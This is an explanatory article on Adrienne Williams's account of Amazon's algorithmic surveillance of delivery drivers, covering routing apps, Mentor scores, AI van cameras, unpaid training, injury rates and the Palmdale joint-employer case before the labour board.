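# Adrienne Williams on the Algorithmic Surveillance of Amazon Delivery Drivers

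## Williams's time as an Amazon driver and how the job is organised

Amazon delivers many of its packages in Amazon-branded vans driven by employees of Delivery Service Partners (DSPs), small firms it contracts with. Amazon still directs much of the driver's day through software. One phone app sets the route, another scores the driving, and since 2021 AI-equipped cameras in the vans have recorded the road and the driver. Using software to assign, pace, judge or discipline work is known as algorithmic management. Adrienne Williams, who drove one of these vans in 2019 and 2020, argues that the surveillance speeds up the job and adds unpaid work, and that it shields Amazon from an employer's duties while collecting data for AI products. Amazon says the technology is for safety.

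Williams began organising in 2018 while teaching at a tech-owned charter school (a publicly funded school run outside the ordinary public system), according to *Adrienne Williams*, her profile at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). She then drove for Amazon. She had hoped that driving would clear her head, she said in a June 2020 speech at the port of Oakland, which the journal Spectre printed as *Passing the Whip to Bezos* (2020). By then she had helped to found Bay Area Amazonians, a group of Amazon workers. She later became a researcher at DAIR and a fellow of Just Tech, a programme of the Social Science Research Council. Just Tech's *Adrienne Williams* describes her project there as a calculator to show drivers how much they are owed for unpaid work.

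### Who runs the driver's day

Amazon started the DSP programme in 2018. Before that, it relied heavily on UPS and the Postal Service for the last leg of a delivery. A DSP owner needs no logistics experience, can hire up to 100 people and leases 20 to 40 vans through an Amazon partner, according to SouthGATV's *Amazon thrived during the pandemic. These drivers say they paid the price*, a CNN story. The network was growing fast while Williams worked in it. Amazon (2020) counted more than 1,000 American DSPs with over 82,000 drivers, and CNBC's film *Amazon DSP drivers reveal the challenges of one-day shipping* (2021) reported more than 2,000 firms and 115,000 drivers.

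On paper, the DSP is the employer. It recruits, hires and can fire the drivers, pays their wages, overtime and benefits, and maintains the vans. In Amazon's own account of a Massachusetts driver's day, the driver's boss is likewise the DSP owner, who hands over the day's route and says how many stops it has.

CNBC reported that Amazon's algorithms, rather than the owner, choose the stops, their order and the load, up to 400 packages per driver per day, and send them to the driver through the Flex app. Drivers follow the route and scan packages on a phone they call the Rabbit. Amazon pays the DSP by the route. It also combines the drivers' safety scores to rate each DSP on a scale from "poor" to "fantastic plus", and pays bonuses to those that score well.

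Amazon can end a DSP's contract. It can also "deactivate" an individual driver, which bars that person from delivering its packages, for offences such as urinating in public or abandoning parcels. A deactivated driver may still be employed by the DSP but may have little work left to do, because DSPs can take on work for other businesses but cannot use the Amazon vans for it. In *Amazon Tells Driver to Keep Delivering Packages Amid Raging Wildfire*, Wilkins cites a driver from DAIR's research who said that Amazon would "go over our DSP and fire us". Williams had made the same point on May Day 2020, outside the Amazon warehouse in Richmond, California. She told the photographer and writer David Bacon, who quoted her in *Amazon workers on May Day*, that drivers hear they work for a contractor and not for Amazon, and asked, "So how come they can fire us?"

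Other companies also contract out delivery. FedEx Ground had around 7,500 contractors in 2021, according to CNBC. Critics object that Amazon controls its drivers closely while keeping a legal distance from them. In *Amazon Drives Low Wages*, Schneider, Weil and colleagues (2025) say that Amazon deliberately makes its relationship with drivers indirect, and they connect this to falling pay and conditions across the delivery industry. Amazon drivers in their survey data earned an average of $19 an hour, compared with $35 for unionised UPS drivers, according to the Shift Project's summary. Whether the law should treat Amazon as an employer of these drivers is a separate dispute, which depends on how much control it has over them.

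### What Williams reported from the job

CNBC dates her employment from November 2019 to July 2020, but she did not drive for all of it. On 1 May 2020 she told Bacon that she was on furlough after four and a half months in the job. That agrees with what she told the news agency AFP the same month, that she had stopped work in March when the schools closed. She then went back, and The Intercept, which had filmed her mostly in May and June for a video about essential workers, found her still driving on 13 July. So she probably drove for between five and seven months, all in the San Francisco Bay Area and partly during the first months of the pandemic.

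The earliest interviews are mostly about money and the virus. Williams told Bacon that she had been promised $21 to $26 an hour with benefits, but got $20 and no benefits. She told AFP that her DSP had offered health cover and failed to provide it. According to CNN, DSPs must insure their full-time drivers. Williams said of the DSPs, "They are expected to pay for health benefits, but most of them can't." She described her immediate boss as supportive, but said that a manager at Amazon laughed when she explained her situation after the schools shut.

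Amazon pointed to temperature checks, masks, a support fund and a temporary raise of $2 an hour for lower-paid workers. Williams said she had first heard that the relief money did not cover her, then that it did, and that she had received none. In mid-July she told The Intercept that she still didn't know why she hadn't been fired. The only change she had reported by then was the temperature check for people entering the warehouse on foot.

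Williams's most specific complaint was about heat. In an interview shortly before 1 August 2020, she told Liberation News that an ambulance had taken her off her route one day after her van overheated her. Her stops were so close together that the van never cooled down, and she said she had photographs showing 122°F (50°C) inside with the air conditioning on. Drivers got one 12-ounce bottle of warm water for a shift of 8 to 12 hours. She asked a manager for a poster or other information on preventing heat illness, but there was none. The Intercept also mentions the heat stroke, and a driver describes the same incident in CNBC's film.

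These accounts agree, but they all seem to come from Williams. Other drivers' accounts provide better support. In July 2024 Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, reported a case of heat stroke at another station that June. It also reported that Amazon had eased an "engine off" rule, so drivers could now leave the air conditioning running while dropping off a package. Williams does not mention such a rule, but if one applied at her station, it would explain why closely spaced stops were the worst. Amazon told Context that it gives drivers sunscreen, electrolyte powder and cooling bandanas, and that anyone who feels unwell should return to the station.

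Williams told CNBC that she averaged 150 to 180 packages a day and sometimes delivered 190. Another driver in the film recalled that their heaviest day had 199 stops and about 320 packages. A speaker in the film says that experienced drivers used to warn keen newcomers to slow down, since delivering 120 packages today would mean 124 tomorrow. Two years later, drivers told Context that Amazon expected 20 to 25 stops an hour.

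Amazon told CNBC that more than 90% of drivers finish their routes ahead of schedule. Its spokesperson told S&P Global (2022) that the routing software accounts for the number of packages and the complexity of the addresses. But the 90% figure includes any drivers who finish early by skipping lunch and running between doors, so it doesn't show that the routes give drivers enough time.

Williams objected to the routes as well as the speed. She told CNBC that designers in Seattle did not understand the areas they were sending people into, and that the app had once placed a destination on the far side of a stretch of water. She asked for an Amazon employee in each region who would listen to drivers and correct the routes. Amazon replied that it was working on gaps in its routing system and hoped to give drivers fewer stops. It already collected reports from drivers through the Rabbit, which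 prompted them at the end of a shift to report any problems or dangers. Williams told Wilkins that she always filled this in and "never saw any response or any change to dangers discussed".

Williams quit in July 2020. She told CNBC that a pit bull had charged her that day and that she had lost five minutes of delivery time locked inside a gated community. Then a co-worker told her that three drivers had fallen ill and that their boss wanted it kept quiet. Within weeks she was helping to organise a car caravan to the Amazon warehouse in San Leandro. The organisers petitioned Amazon to close the building for cleaning and give everyone who worked there two weeks of paid quarantine. She told Liberation News that she herself wanted to be able to pay the rent and see a doctor.

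In 2022 she appeared on the public radio station KQED with Timnit Gebru, DAIR's founder. KQED's *The Fight for “Ethical AI” and the Hidden Laborers Behind Artificial Intelligence* introduces her as a former driver who organised against unsafe conditions, but it quotes only from an essay the two had just published with the researcher Milagros Miceli. That essay contains her best-known detail from the job.

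### The seat belt

In *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, Williams, Miceli and Gebru write that drivers fasten and unfasten their seat belts about 90 to 300 times a day, which alone is enough to put them behind schedule. Williams and many of her colleagues therefore buckled their belts behind their backs, so that the monitoring systems registered a fastened belt and they could get in and out without touching it. A speaker in CNBC's film, quite possibly Williams herself, describes the same habit and says everybody she knew did it.

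The essay does not time the manoeuvre, so the following is only an illustration. Suppose that unbuckling and buckling again costs ten seconds a stop:

- 90 stops × 10 seconds = 900 seconds, or 15 minutes
- 190 stops × 10 seconds = 1,900 seconds, or about 32 minutes
- 300 stops × 10 seconds = 3,000 seconds, or 50 minutes

The middle line is roughly the ceiling for Williams's own days, if each of her 190 packages had gone to a different address. The last line is the top of the essay's range and takes up a twelfth of a ten-hour shift. Drivers in the CNBC film said that leaving a route to find a toilet took 30 to 45 minutes, so on a very heavy day dealing with the belt could take longer than that. At five seconds per stop, half the assumed time, 300 stops still take 25 minutes. Whatever the exact number, a trivial action repeated at every stop uses time that drivers could spend on things like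 lunch.

A seat belt is meant to keep the driver in the seat in a crash, but the sensor detects only whether the buckle is latched. This is a reasonable thing to measure because a latched buckle normally means the driver is wearing the belt. But when drivers are penalised for an open buckle and using the belt properly puts them behind on a tight schedule, they can satisfy both demands by latching it behind their backs, which leaves them unprotected. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop working once it becomes a target. It also makes the data misleading, because a manager looking at the belt records would see good compliance on the routes where drivers were under the most pressure to cheat.

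It is not quite clear which system monitored the seat belts, because the essay mentions only surveillance systems. The guide to Mentor, the eDriving app that scored Williams's driving, lists acceleration, braking, cornering, phone distraction and speeding among the things it was built to score, but not belts. A sensor in the van's own buckle seems the most likely candidate. Such sensors can also record violations when the belt is fastened. A driver in Wilkins's article said that he lost his job after the belt sensors on his DSP's vans broke down and recorded seven violations, all while he was wearing his belt.

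Amazon could fairly take the story as an argument for cameras. A driver-facing camera can show where the belt is, and CNBC lists an unfastened belt among the 16 safety issues that the van cameras can detect. Cameras would close the loophole, but they would not give drivers back the 15 or 50 minutes. Unless the schedule changed too, drivers would have to find that time elsewhere.

### What she knows at first hand

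Williams never drove under those cameras. In *Zombie Trainers and a New Era of Forced Labor* she writes that she was lucky to have quit a month before Amazon made them mandatory, but the gap was probably longer. At the start of February 2021, Common Dreams (2021) relayed a report that Amazon was still testing the cameras, made by Netradyne, in a handful of vans. By late March, Common Dreams was covering the consent form that drivers had to sign or lose their jobs. If she left in July 2020, the gap was closer to seven months than one. The July date seems more reliable, because CNBC reported it within a year and it fits The Intercept's interview, whereas the essay mentions the one-month gap only in passing.

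Williams used Mentor and the Rabbit herself. She complained about Mentor as early as 2020, and Amazon responded by telling The Intercept that it required the app only on the delivery devices it provided, not on drivers' own phones. Her knowledge of the cameras and of Project Cheetah, a system for drivers' complaints introduced after she left, comes from interviews, documents and other people's reporting. Her published work does not always distinguish between what she experienced and what she learned from these sources. *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility* (Williams and Miceli, 2023) describes Mentor and the cameras together in the same general terms, so a reader could easily assume she had worked with both.

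Some of what she said in 2020 was second-hand as well. The count of three or four Covid cases at San Leandro came from a colleague who was keeping a tally. She also believed that Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, had designed the business to keep drivers and warehouse workers from talking to each other. She may have seen for herself that the two groups were kept apart, but she was inferring his motive.

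Williams's months as a driver may not have been typical. She worked in one region, at an unusual time, and for an employer whose failure to provide health cover may or may not have been common. When other drivers made similar complaints to CNN, Amazon replied that they did not reflect the experience of the vast majority of its DSP drivers, according to the CNN story carried by KVIA. Williams's testimony alone cannot establish how common her experience was. *Driven Down*, her later report on driver surveillance with Alex Hanna and Sandra Barcenas, combines her experience with in-depth interviews with other drivers, according to *How Amazon Is Laying Off Some Workers While Spying on Others* (Muldowney and Hanna, 2025).

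## How drivers are tracked, scored and penalised

DAIR published *Driven Down* in October 2025, with Williams as lead author. In its subtitle, *Driven Down* accuses Amazon of using workplace technology to steal wages, hide labour, intensify poor working conditions and evade responsibility. Williams, Hanna and Barcenas interviewed drivers from around the United States and changed the drivers' names to protect them from retaliation. This account of their findings relies on the newsletter by Muldowney and Hanna and on Wilkins's article for Futurism, which quotes four of the drivers: Johnny, Pablo, Madeline and Elizabeth. Neither source gives the number of interviews or explains how DAIR found the drivers.

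Interviews like these are good for finding out how a penalty comes about and what a driver does to avoid the next one. They can't show how many drivers have had the same experience, and people with a grievance are presumably more willing to talk about Amazon, so claims about drivers in general need other evidence. Williams's time in the job would have helped her ask the right questions, but she also had firm views about the answers. DAIR summarises the project, *Worker surveillance and wage theft*, as being about how surveillance "allows corporations like Amazon to steal wages", which assumes something the interviews might have tested. The drivers may still be right about what happened to them.

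### The Flex app and the route

Drivers start a shift by collecting an Android phone and logging in to the Flex app with facial recognition to get the day's route, Rosenblum (2026) writes in *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell's "1984" Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans*.

Amazon can then follow the route as it happens. *What Trump Delivered for Amazon* (Eidelson, 2026) draws on thousands of pages of company records from a labour board case about one DSP, Battle-Tested Strategies in Palmdale, California. Bloomberg Businessweek obtained the records through freedom-of-information requests. According to them, DSPs must share their drivers' live locations with Amazon, and Amazon's systems colour-code places where a driver has stayed too long, from yellow through orange to red.

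Those colours don't show whether a driver made a long stop to wait at a locked gate or to eat, and the DSP has to explain the stop. Johnathon Ervin, who owned Battle-Tested Strategies, testified that Amazon asked him during shifts why his drivers were falling behind and told him they had "stopped too much". One of those drivers, Deion Steppes, said Amazon marked him down for slow delivery on a day when a customer had threatened him with a shotgun. Even permitted breaks can attract attention. In UNI Global Union's *Life in the Amazon Panopticon* (2023), a survey of Amazon workers in eight countries, a Spanish driver said they usually split up their 30-minute break, and the one time they took it all at once, the office called to see what was happening.

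The count of stops can also mislead, because one "stop" may cover several neighbouring houses. An American driver in the same survey estimated that this added 20 to 50 uncounted drop-offs per route. Drivers told Eidelson that on some days they had an average of two minutes per stop. On a hypothetical route of 180 stops, that would be 360 minutes. If those stops included 40 extra drop-offs, the driver would have about 98 seconds for each of the 220 drop-offs, including driving time.

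Amazon again said that most routes finish on time, that there are "no fixed quotas" and that the routes include several breaks. This is compatible with what the drivers say, because a target that changes with each day's route isn't fixed, even though the driver has to meet it.

Amazon and some drivers also disagree about whether drivers must follow the planned order of stops. Amazon instructed DSPs to tell drivers to "trust your delivery route" even where it "may seem circular", because the software avoids inefficient manoeuvres such as left turns. Amazon calls this a recommendation, but some drivers said their managers told them to follow the route exactly. Both accounts may be right, since a DSP whose income depends on Amazon's ratings has reason to treat a recommendation as an order.

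The most serious routing complaint in Wilkins's article comes from Johnny, whose route near Big Bear Lake, California, led into a wildfire. He radioed dispatch, expecting to be called back to the warehouse. By his account, Amazon answered, "I know it's not safe, deliver what you can." He feared extra training, fewer hours or dismissal if he refused. Amazon told Eidelson that it doesn't expect drivers to deliver where they feel unsafe.

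### Mentor and the oncoming truck

Mentor uses the driver's phone to score how the van is moving. The DSP sees the score, which can affect the driver's pay, according to CNN Business' *Amazon is putting cameras in its delivery vans*. A Spanish driver in the UNI survey said managers threaten sanctions when the score is low.

Drivers told CNN Business that Mentor could mistakenly record harsh braking or hard cornering when the phone fell or slid across the van. An incoming text could count as distraction even if the driver never looked at it. Amazon said it works with vendors to improve their products, but would not say whether it was satisfied with Mentor.

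Pablo's case is more troubling because the phone seems to have measured the van's movement correctly. He braked very hard because a truck was coming towards him in his own lane. He guessed that its driver had fallen asleep. The driver swerved at the last moment and the truck rolled over. Mentor recorded a hard-braking infraction, and Pablo's DSP sent him a scolding text. He told the DSP to check the Netradyne footage, which cleared him.

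Pablo's Mentor score still fell from about 850 to about 650. He asked his manager how to get the points back, since the event wasn't his fault, but the manager didn't know. Pablo concluded that next time he was "just gonna crash to keep my score".

It makes sense to record hard braking, because someone who does it every day is probably driving too close to other vehicles or not paying attention. But a single hard stop may be the right response to a hazard, and braking data alone can't show whether it was. The footage could have shown this in Pablo's case, but the manager who had seen it didn't know how to change the score. Amazon says that DSPs and drivers can dispute any item they think is inaccurate. Perhaps there was a procedure and this manager hadn't heard of it, but that wouldn't have helped Pablo. Wilkins does not report whether he lost money or shifts because of the lower score.

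Pablo was presumably being sarcastic about crashing, but a French driver in the UNI survey reported a fairly serious accident after not daring to make an emergency stop, for fear of lowering the Mentor score. The driver also reported no longer braking by reflex when deer crossed the road. The survey predates *Driven Down* by more than two years, so the driver can't have been echoing it. This is only one person's explanation of one crash, but it suggests that the incentive Pablo complained about can affect how people drive.

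Mentor scores can also make driving look safer than it is. According to a 2021 story in The Verge Today, based on reporting by Vice, some DSPs had drivers switch the app off once it had logged a good score, so that they could drive faster for the rest of the shift. A fleet's high scores may therefore cover only part of its driving.

### The Netradyne camera

The camera has four lenses, one facing the road, one facing the driver and two facing the sides, according to HotHardware's *Why Are Amazon's AI Camera Overlords Punishing Good Delivery Drivers?* *Eyes on Drivers*, a deeplearning.ai article, adds that the camera contains an accelerometer and a gyroscope, which measure changes in speed and rotation. According to Amazon's consent form, quoted by Common Dreams, the technology also tracks miles driven and following distance. When the system detects any of 16 unsafe behaviours, it warns the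 driver aloud and uploads a video to Amazon. Drivers can also upload video, for example if someone approaches the van.

Amazon told Eidelson that the cameras are meant to protect drivers and that drivers can turn them off during breaks. It said that only "a limited number of trained personnel" review footage, and only after a specific safety event. This partly answers the privacy complaint but does less for drivers who worry about false infractions. They would want someone to check the footage before an event counts against them, and Amazon did not say whether anyone does.

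Drivers report many kinds of error. Johnny said the camera sometimes recorded him as distracted when he was looking straight at the road. Others told Eidelson that it had flagged them for yawning or drinking water, or because their breasts hid the seat belt. The Next Web (2021) describes infractions for glancing at a side mirror, which safe driving requires. An American driver in the UNI survey got a distraction infraction for reaching into a bag for an inhaler during an asthma attack on a motorway. The camera may have detected the distraction correctly, and the mistake, if there was one, was to treat a medical emergency like any other lapse.

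Madeline complained that drivers have to "slam" on the brakes when a light turns yellow, whatever is behind them, because the camera will record an infraction if they go through on red. But Mentor penalises hard braking. A driver close to the junction when the light changes may therefore have to choose between two infractions, and braking hard could also cause a collision from behind. Approaching every green light slowly would avoid the problem, but the route may not allow enough time.

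The penalty can be small. In a 2021 Motherboard report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Jamie Gomez, who drove in Sugar Land, Texas, said that false camera events had lowered the score his DSP used to award prizes such as rain jackets. Each week he asked what he had done wrong. His DSP emailed Amazon for the images, but Amazon didn't respond. The procedure may have improved since then. In 2026, Amazon told Eidelson that drivers can dispute infractions.

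Johnny's dismissal is a worse example, although the fault lay with the seat-belt sensors rather than the camera. His DSP had already told Amazon about the problem, according to Wilkins. Amazon had told CNN Business in 2021 that a driver could not lose the job over a single mistake, but seven false violations apparently still pushed Johnny's safety score past the cut-off. He learned of his dismissal by phone call and voicemail.

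There is a reasonable argument that the cameras improve safety. Matthew Camden, a researcher at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, told CNN Business that older driver-monitoring systems had reduced crashes by 38.1%, and he expected real-time warnings to reduce them further. Companies selling AI systems reported reductions of more than 50%, but Camden said independent researchers had not yet studied those systems. Some drivers also saw benefits. Juan Ramos, who delivered in Garland, Texas, liked the warnings about speed and following distance and thought footage could clear drivers after a crash. Footage later cleared Pablo after his near miss.

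Amazon says the cameras have led to fewer accidents and less distracted driving. In early 2021 it declined to give CNN Business data on whether they had improved safety, and the reply Eidelson printed five years later contains no crash figures. A fall in infractions would not prove that the cameras improved safety, since drivers may learn what sets them off. It would be more useful to compare crash rates in similar vans on similar routes, with and without the cameras.

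Muldowney and Hanna report that the apps instead reduce safety, because drivers rush and skip breaks to keep up. The interviews make this plausible, but they cannot establish the net effect either, because the cameras may well prevent some crashes while the schedules cause others.

### Rankings

An infraction matters partly because it can also affect the driver's employer. According to records Eidelson obtained, Amazon ranks DSP drivers by performance and gives each DSP owner a leaderboard of their staff. Ervin testified that his pay per package would drop if Amazon rated his company "fantastic" instead of "fantastic-plus". So a manager may believe a driver's explanation and still want the infractions to stop.

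Customer complaints can also hurt a driver's standing. If a customer reports a missing package, Amazon sends the DSP what drivers call a "concession", according to Labor Notes' *Surveillance, Stress, and No Bathrooms*. A superior then reprimands the driver, which can happen even when a thief took the package from the doorstep.

These records are the best support for Williams's account of who monitors drivers. She could see her own scores and hear what her manager said about them, but she couldn't see Amazon's internal systems. The records confirm that Amazon ranks individual drivers whom it doesn't employ. They come from a case about a single DSP, but Amazon defends its contract standards as common across the delivery industry and doesn't claim that Ervin's contract was unusual.

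### The complaint channels

Williams never saw any result from the end-of-shift reports she made on the Rabbit. Amazon later introduced Project Cheetah, a web form for sending complaints from drivers and DSPs to the company. Williams calls it a "red herring" and thinks its purpose is to monitor disgruntled workers who might want a union.

Elizabeth told DAIR that Amazon could take months to resolve an issue raised through Cheetah, if it ever did. Johnny said, "I never did it. It never worked," but he apparently hadn't tried it, so his account is weaker evidence. He also said that customers had pulled guns on drivers, and that Amazon had promised to blacklist their house but hadn't. Michael Leib, one of Ervin's former drivers, recalled a similar broken promise about a house where dogs had bitten him. Amazon says it values and acts on driver feedback, and that drivers can flag dogs in its app.

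Drivers at different DSPs thus agree that complaints often go nowhere. Their agreement doesn't establish Williams's claim that Cheetah is meant to identify union supporters. Many large companies with no such aim also have slow, useless complaint systems, and none of these drivers describes Amazon using a Cheetah complaint against anyone.

### Surveys and injury figures

Schneider and colleagues provide the best comparison with other companies. About 60% of the Amazon drivers in their data got feedback on their speed from a device more than once a week, and 60% reported a leaderboard at work. Both figures were about 30% at FedEx. The gap was smaller for monitoring of work quality, which about 75% of Amazon drivers reported, compared with 60% at UPS and 55% at FedEx. UPS has used sensors to track its drivers for more than 20 years, so tracking is not unique to Amazon. Amazon stands out more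 for how often it tells drivers about their speed, which fits Williams's argument that the technology makes them work faster.

The Amazon figures come from only 279 drivers, some of whom delivered in their own cars for the separate Amazon Flex programme. The Shift Project recruited people through Facebook and Instagram advertisements between 2020 and 2024, so the sample wasn't random. It used the same method for all three companies, which makes the comparison between them more trustworthy than any single percentage. In a random sample of 279, a result of 60% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, far too small to explain a 30-point gap.

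UNI's survey includes no such comparison. Of its 248 drivers, 88.7% said company apps monitored their performance, and 38.3% said cameras in the vehicle did. About two-thirds (65.7%) said productivity monitoring had harmed their physical health. UNI is a federation of unions and recruited respondents partly through Amazon workers' organisations, so critics of the company were probably more likely to answer. The survey is therefore better evidence that drivers in several countries have these complaints than of how common the complaints are.

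Critics of Amazon also cite a rate of 18.3 injuries per 100 DSP drivers in 2021. The figure comes from *The Worst Mile* (2022) by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions. The Center analysed injury reports that Amazon and its contractors had filed with OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. For 2020, it had found 13.3 injuries per 100 drivers, compared with 9 at UPS, according to The Columbian's *Amazon delivery drivers are injured more often than the company's warehouse workers*.

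Vote Smart's *Baldwin Joins Bipartisan Group of Senators in Calling Out Amazon's Mistreatment* (2024) reprints a later letter in which a group of senators wrote that "nearly one in five drivers was injured on the job". The figure is a rate of 18.3 injuries per 100 full-time-equivalent workers, and the share of drivers injured can be lower because many don't stay for a whole year. If 150 people passed through 100 full-time jobs, 18.3 injuries would affect at most about 12% of them, which would still be a very high rate.

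Injuries rose by 38% in the year that Amazon introduced the cameras, but this is weak evidence about whether the cameras work. The reports cover injuries of every kind, including those a camera won't prevent, such as a twisted ankle on a kerb.

More recent figures are lower, though they cover different groups of workers. The New York City Comptroller found 9.2 injuries per 100 employees at Amazon's DSPs in the city in 2023 and 2024. That is about half the national rate for 2021, but this doesn't show that the national rate has halved, because New York may never have been typical. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure To Deliver* (2025) gives a rate of 6.0 for 2024, which is based on Amazon's own filings and should not be read as a rate for DSP drivers. High injury rates extend beyond Amazon. Across last-mile delivery in New York, the rate of injuries serious enough to keep people off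 work or move them to other duties was 7.2 per 100 workers, nearly five times the national average for all jobs, and two FedEx sites in Brooklyn had rates above 20.

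## Unpaid work and the dispute over who employs the drivers

Drivers can lose points for an infraction. Williams and Miceli write that when Mentor records one, the driver also has to complete unpaid "homework", which is training done off the clock. Drivers have reported that ignoring it can lead to dismissal. Williams and Miceli call the practice a form of wage theft.

This kind of loss is hard to see. If a DSP pays less than the agreed rate, drivers can see it on the payslip. But a payslip lists only the hours a driver clocked, so an accurate one can still leave out an evening spent on a braking lesson. Drivers have little evidence of that time unless they keep their own record. Just Tech's description of Williams's project gives outsourcing as another reason the loss goes unnoticed. Presumably this is because the DSP issues the payslip, while the apps that lead to the homework are part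 of Amazon's system.

### The estimates

A slide on DAIR's project page puts the loss at $2,500 to $2,600 for stand-up meetings, the briefings before a shift, and at $1,875 to $7,800 for Mentor. It also lists AI-powered cameras, without an amount. DAIR doesn't give the period, the wage or the number of minutes behind these figures. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, the Mentor range works out as follows:

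- $1,875 ÷ $15 = 125 hours
- $7,800 ÷ $15 = 520 hours

If the period is a year, 520 hours means ten hours of homework a week, or an extra shift. At a higher wage of $19 an hour, the average that Schneider and colleagues found for Amazon drivers, the range would fall to about 99 to 411 hours.

The amounts themselves offer a clue to the missing inputs. $2,500 and $2,600 are exactly $50 a week for 50 and 52 weeks, so the estimates are probably annual. Williams earned $20 an hour, and time and a half on that is $30. At $30, $50 a week would pay for 20 minutes of meetings a day, five days a week. The same assumptions turn the Mentor range into 15 minutes to an hour a day:

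- 15 minutes × 5 days × 50 weeks = 62.5 hours, or $1,875
- 60 minutes × 5 days × 52 weeks = 260 hours, or $7,800

This is only a guess at the method, and twice as many minutes at $15 an hour would produce the same totals. Both versions assume the driver has homework every working day of the year. That might be true of someone whom Mentor penalises constantly, but it seems unlikely for a driver with good scores, so the range shouldn't be read as an average loss.

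There is little evidence on how long a lesson takes. A driver in the Palmdale labour board case described a five-minute training video. At $30 an hour, watching one such video every working day for 50 weeks would come to $625, a third of DAIR's lower figure. The calculator Williams planned would handle this uncertainty better than a single range if drivers could enter their own minutes and wages.

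Whether drivers are paid for the stand-up meetings depends on when the DSP has them clock in. According to the records Eidelson obtained, Amazon gave DSP owners talking points for these meetings and told them to leave time for Amazon's presentations. The meetings are clearly part of the job, so a DSP that requires drivers to attend before clocking in would probably owe them for the time.

### When an employer must pay for training

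US federal wage rules allow an employer to leave training time unpaid only if the training takes place outside normal hours, is voluntary, is not directly related to the worker's job, and involves no productive work. Training does not count as voluntary if the employer leads workers to believe that skipping it would harm their position.

Mentor homework, as Williams describes it, fails this test, and failing one condition would be enough. A lesson on braking is directly related to driving a van, and it isn't voluntary if a driver can lose shifts or the job by ignoring it. The homework may also count as overtime for a driver with four ten-hour shifts, because federal law generally requires time and a half after 40 hours. A driver with three shifts may have to rely on state law or a contract to be paid for the homework, because federal law mainly guarantees a minimum wage and overtime.

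The legal argument is fairly strong if the facts are right, but the facts are much less certain. Drivers would have to show that their DSP required the homework and didn't pay for it, and how often this happened. Practice may well differ between DSPs. One might let drivers watch the lessons at the station on paid time, while another sends them a link in the evening. Williams and Miceli don't say how many drivers reported unpaid homework or which DSPs they worked for. If the app logs when a driver opens and finishes each lesson, comparing those logs with the DSP's timesheets would give better evidence than people's memories.

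Deion Steppes, who drove for Battle-Tested Strategies in Palmdale, testified that Amazon took him off the road because he hadn't completed a five-minute training video. He struggled for days to log in to Amazon's portal, then went weeks without pay while he waited for Amazon to reactivate him. His testimony supports Williams's claim that drivers can't safely ignore required training. It does not show that an infraction led to the video, or that he would have had to watch it unpaid. His largest loss came from shifts he didn't work, which the rule on training time doesn't cover. At Williams's $20 an hour, two missed 40-hour weeks would cost $1,600, far more than five minutes' pay.

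Amazon told the New York City Council in 2026 that van cameras alert DSPs to unsafe driving, and that DSPs can then provide "additional coaching". It did not say whether DSPs pay drivers for coaching time. Amazon also says that DSPs make their own decisions about hiring and route assignments. On this view, if a DSP failed to pay drivers for training, the DSP, not Amazon, would be breaking the law.

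The DSP would owe the wages whether or not Amazon was also an employer. But if Amazon counted as a joint employer under wage law, a driver might also be able to claim them from Amazon. This matters most when a DSP has closed, as Battle-Tested Strategies did.

### Control without employment

Williams also claims that Amazon uses technology to direct drivers while denying that it employs them. Her co-author Alex Hanna told Wilkins that the technology is "central to keeping control".

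A company once had to send supervisors to manage a contractor's staff, and a supervisor giving orders to another firm's workers is fairly obvious evidence of control. Amazon can use software to set a route and flag a long stop without anyone from Amazon speaking to the driver. The DSP's manager then delivers the reprimand. Shaw, in *Amazon Surveillance and the NLRB's Joint Employer Rule*, argued that the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces union rights, should therefore count surveillance as a form of control when it decides who employs a worker. A bipartisan group of senators made a similar argument to Amazon in June 2024, citing the AI surveillance as one reason it "seems clear that a joint employer relationship exists", according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Appears to Be Joint Employer of Drivers, Senators Say* (2024).

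The Palmdale case came close to testing this. In 2023 Amazon told Ervin, the owner of Battle-Tested Strategies, that it was ending his contract. Within a week he let the Teamsters union sign up his drivers at work, and then negotiated a union contract with them. In September 2024 the NLRB's general counsel, its chief prosecutor, issued a complaint arguing that Amazon was the drivers' joint employer and had to bargain with them too. The general counsel also accused Amazon of threats and retaliation.

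At the trial, which opened in September 2025, Amazon refused to hand over documents that the NLRB had subpoenaed. Ervin cooperated, and Eidelson reports that many of Amazon's rules came out anyway. The contract bound DSPs to Amazon's current policies and any it added later. Amazon could use the data it collected from DSPs, including drivers' live locations, "without restriction". New drivers needed Amazon's approval, and it could reject them on criteria it kept secret. It also decided which firms DSPs could use for oil changes. When too few of Ervin's drivers followed the uniform rules, Amazon cut what it paid him per package. Ervin testified that Amazon sometimes redeployed his drivers without going through him to meet the day's targets.

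Several of these powers, such as vetoing a new driver or enforcing a dress code, have little to do with software. The records therefore give stronger support to Williams's general point, that Amazon directs people it says it doesn't employ, than to the idea that technology makes this possible. The contract gives Amazon much of its power over DSPs, and the software lets Amazon use that power during the shift, for example by asking why a particular driver has fallen behind.

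Amazon replied that DSPs run their own businesses and that its contract terms are common in the industry. Christine Chan, a DSP owner, compared the arrangement to a fast-food franchise and said, "I run my own business." Amazon's lawyer pointed out that the contract did not stop Ervin from raising wages out of his own pocket, and that Ervin also expected his suppliers to keep to their contracts. This argument has some force, since a customer can set strict terms without becoming an employer. But Amazon was Ervin's only customer and set what it paid him, so his freedom to raise wages was limited in practice.

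Amazon also said it dropped Ervin for safety violations, including vans with faulty brakes, and that he recognized the union as revenge. Ervin says Amazon retaliated against him. Their dispute affects how far to trust his account of their quarrels, but it matters less for the contract terms, which are in Amazon's own documents. Andrew Elmore, a law professor at Boston University, called the evidence that Amazon was a joint employer "unusually strong".

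No judge ruled on that evidence. In December 2025 the Senate confirmed Crystal Carey, who had represented Amazon in private practice, as the NLRB's general counsel. On 12 April 2026, the day before testimony was due to resume, her office proposed a settlement. Amazon would give Ervin's former drivers two weeks' pay and post a notice promising not to threaten or retaliate against workers at the warehouse. It would admit no wrongdoing and would not be considered a joint employer.

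Carey had told Eidelson in February that her ethics agreement did not require her to step aside, because a year had passed since she represented Amazon and her old firm was not handling this case. Amazon's lawyer argued that the drivers were better off getting money now than after years of appeals. The Teamsters had mainly wanted the right to bargain with Amazon, which the settlement did not give them.

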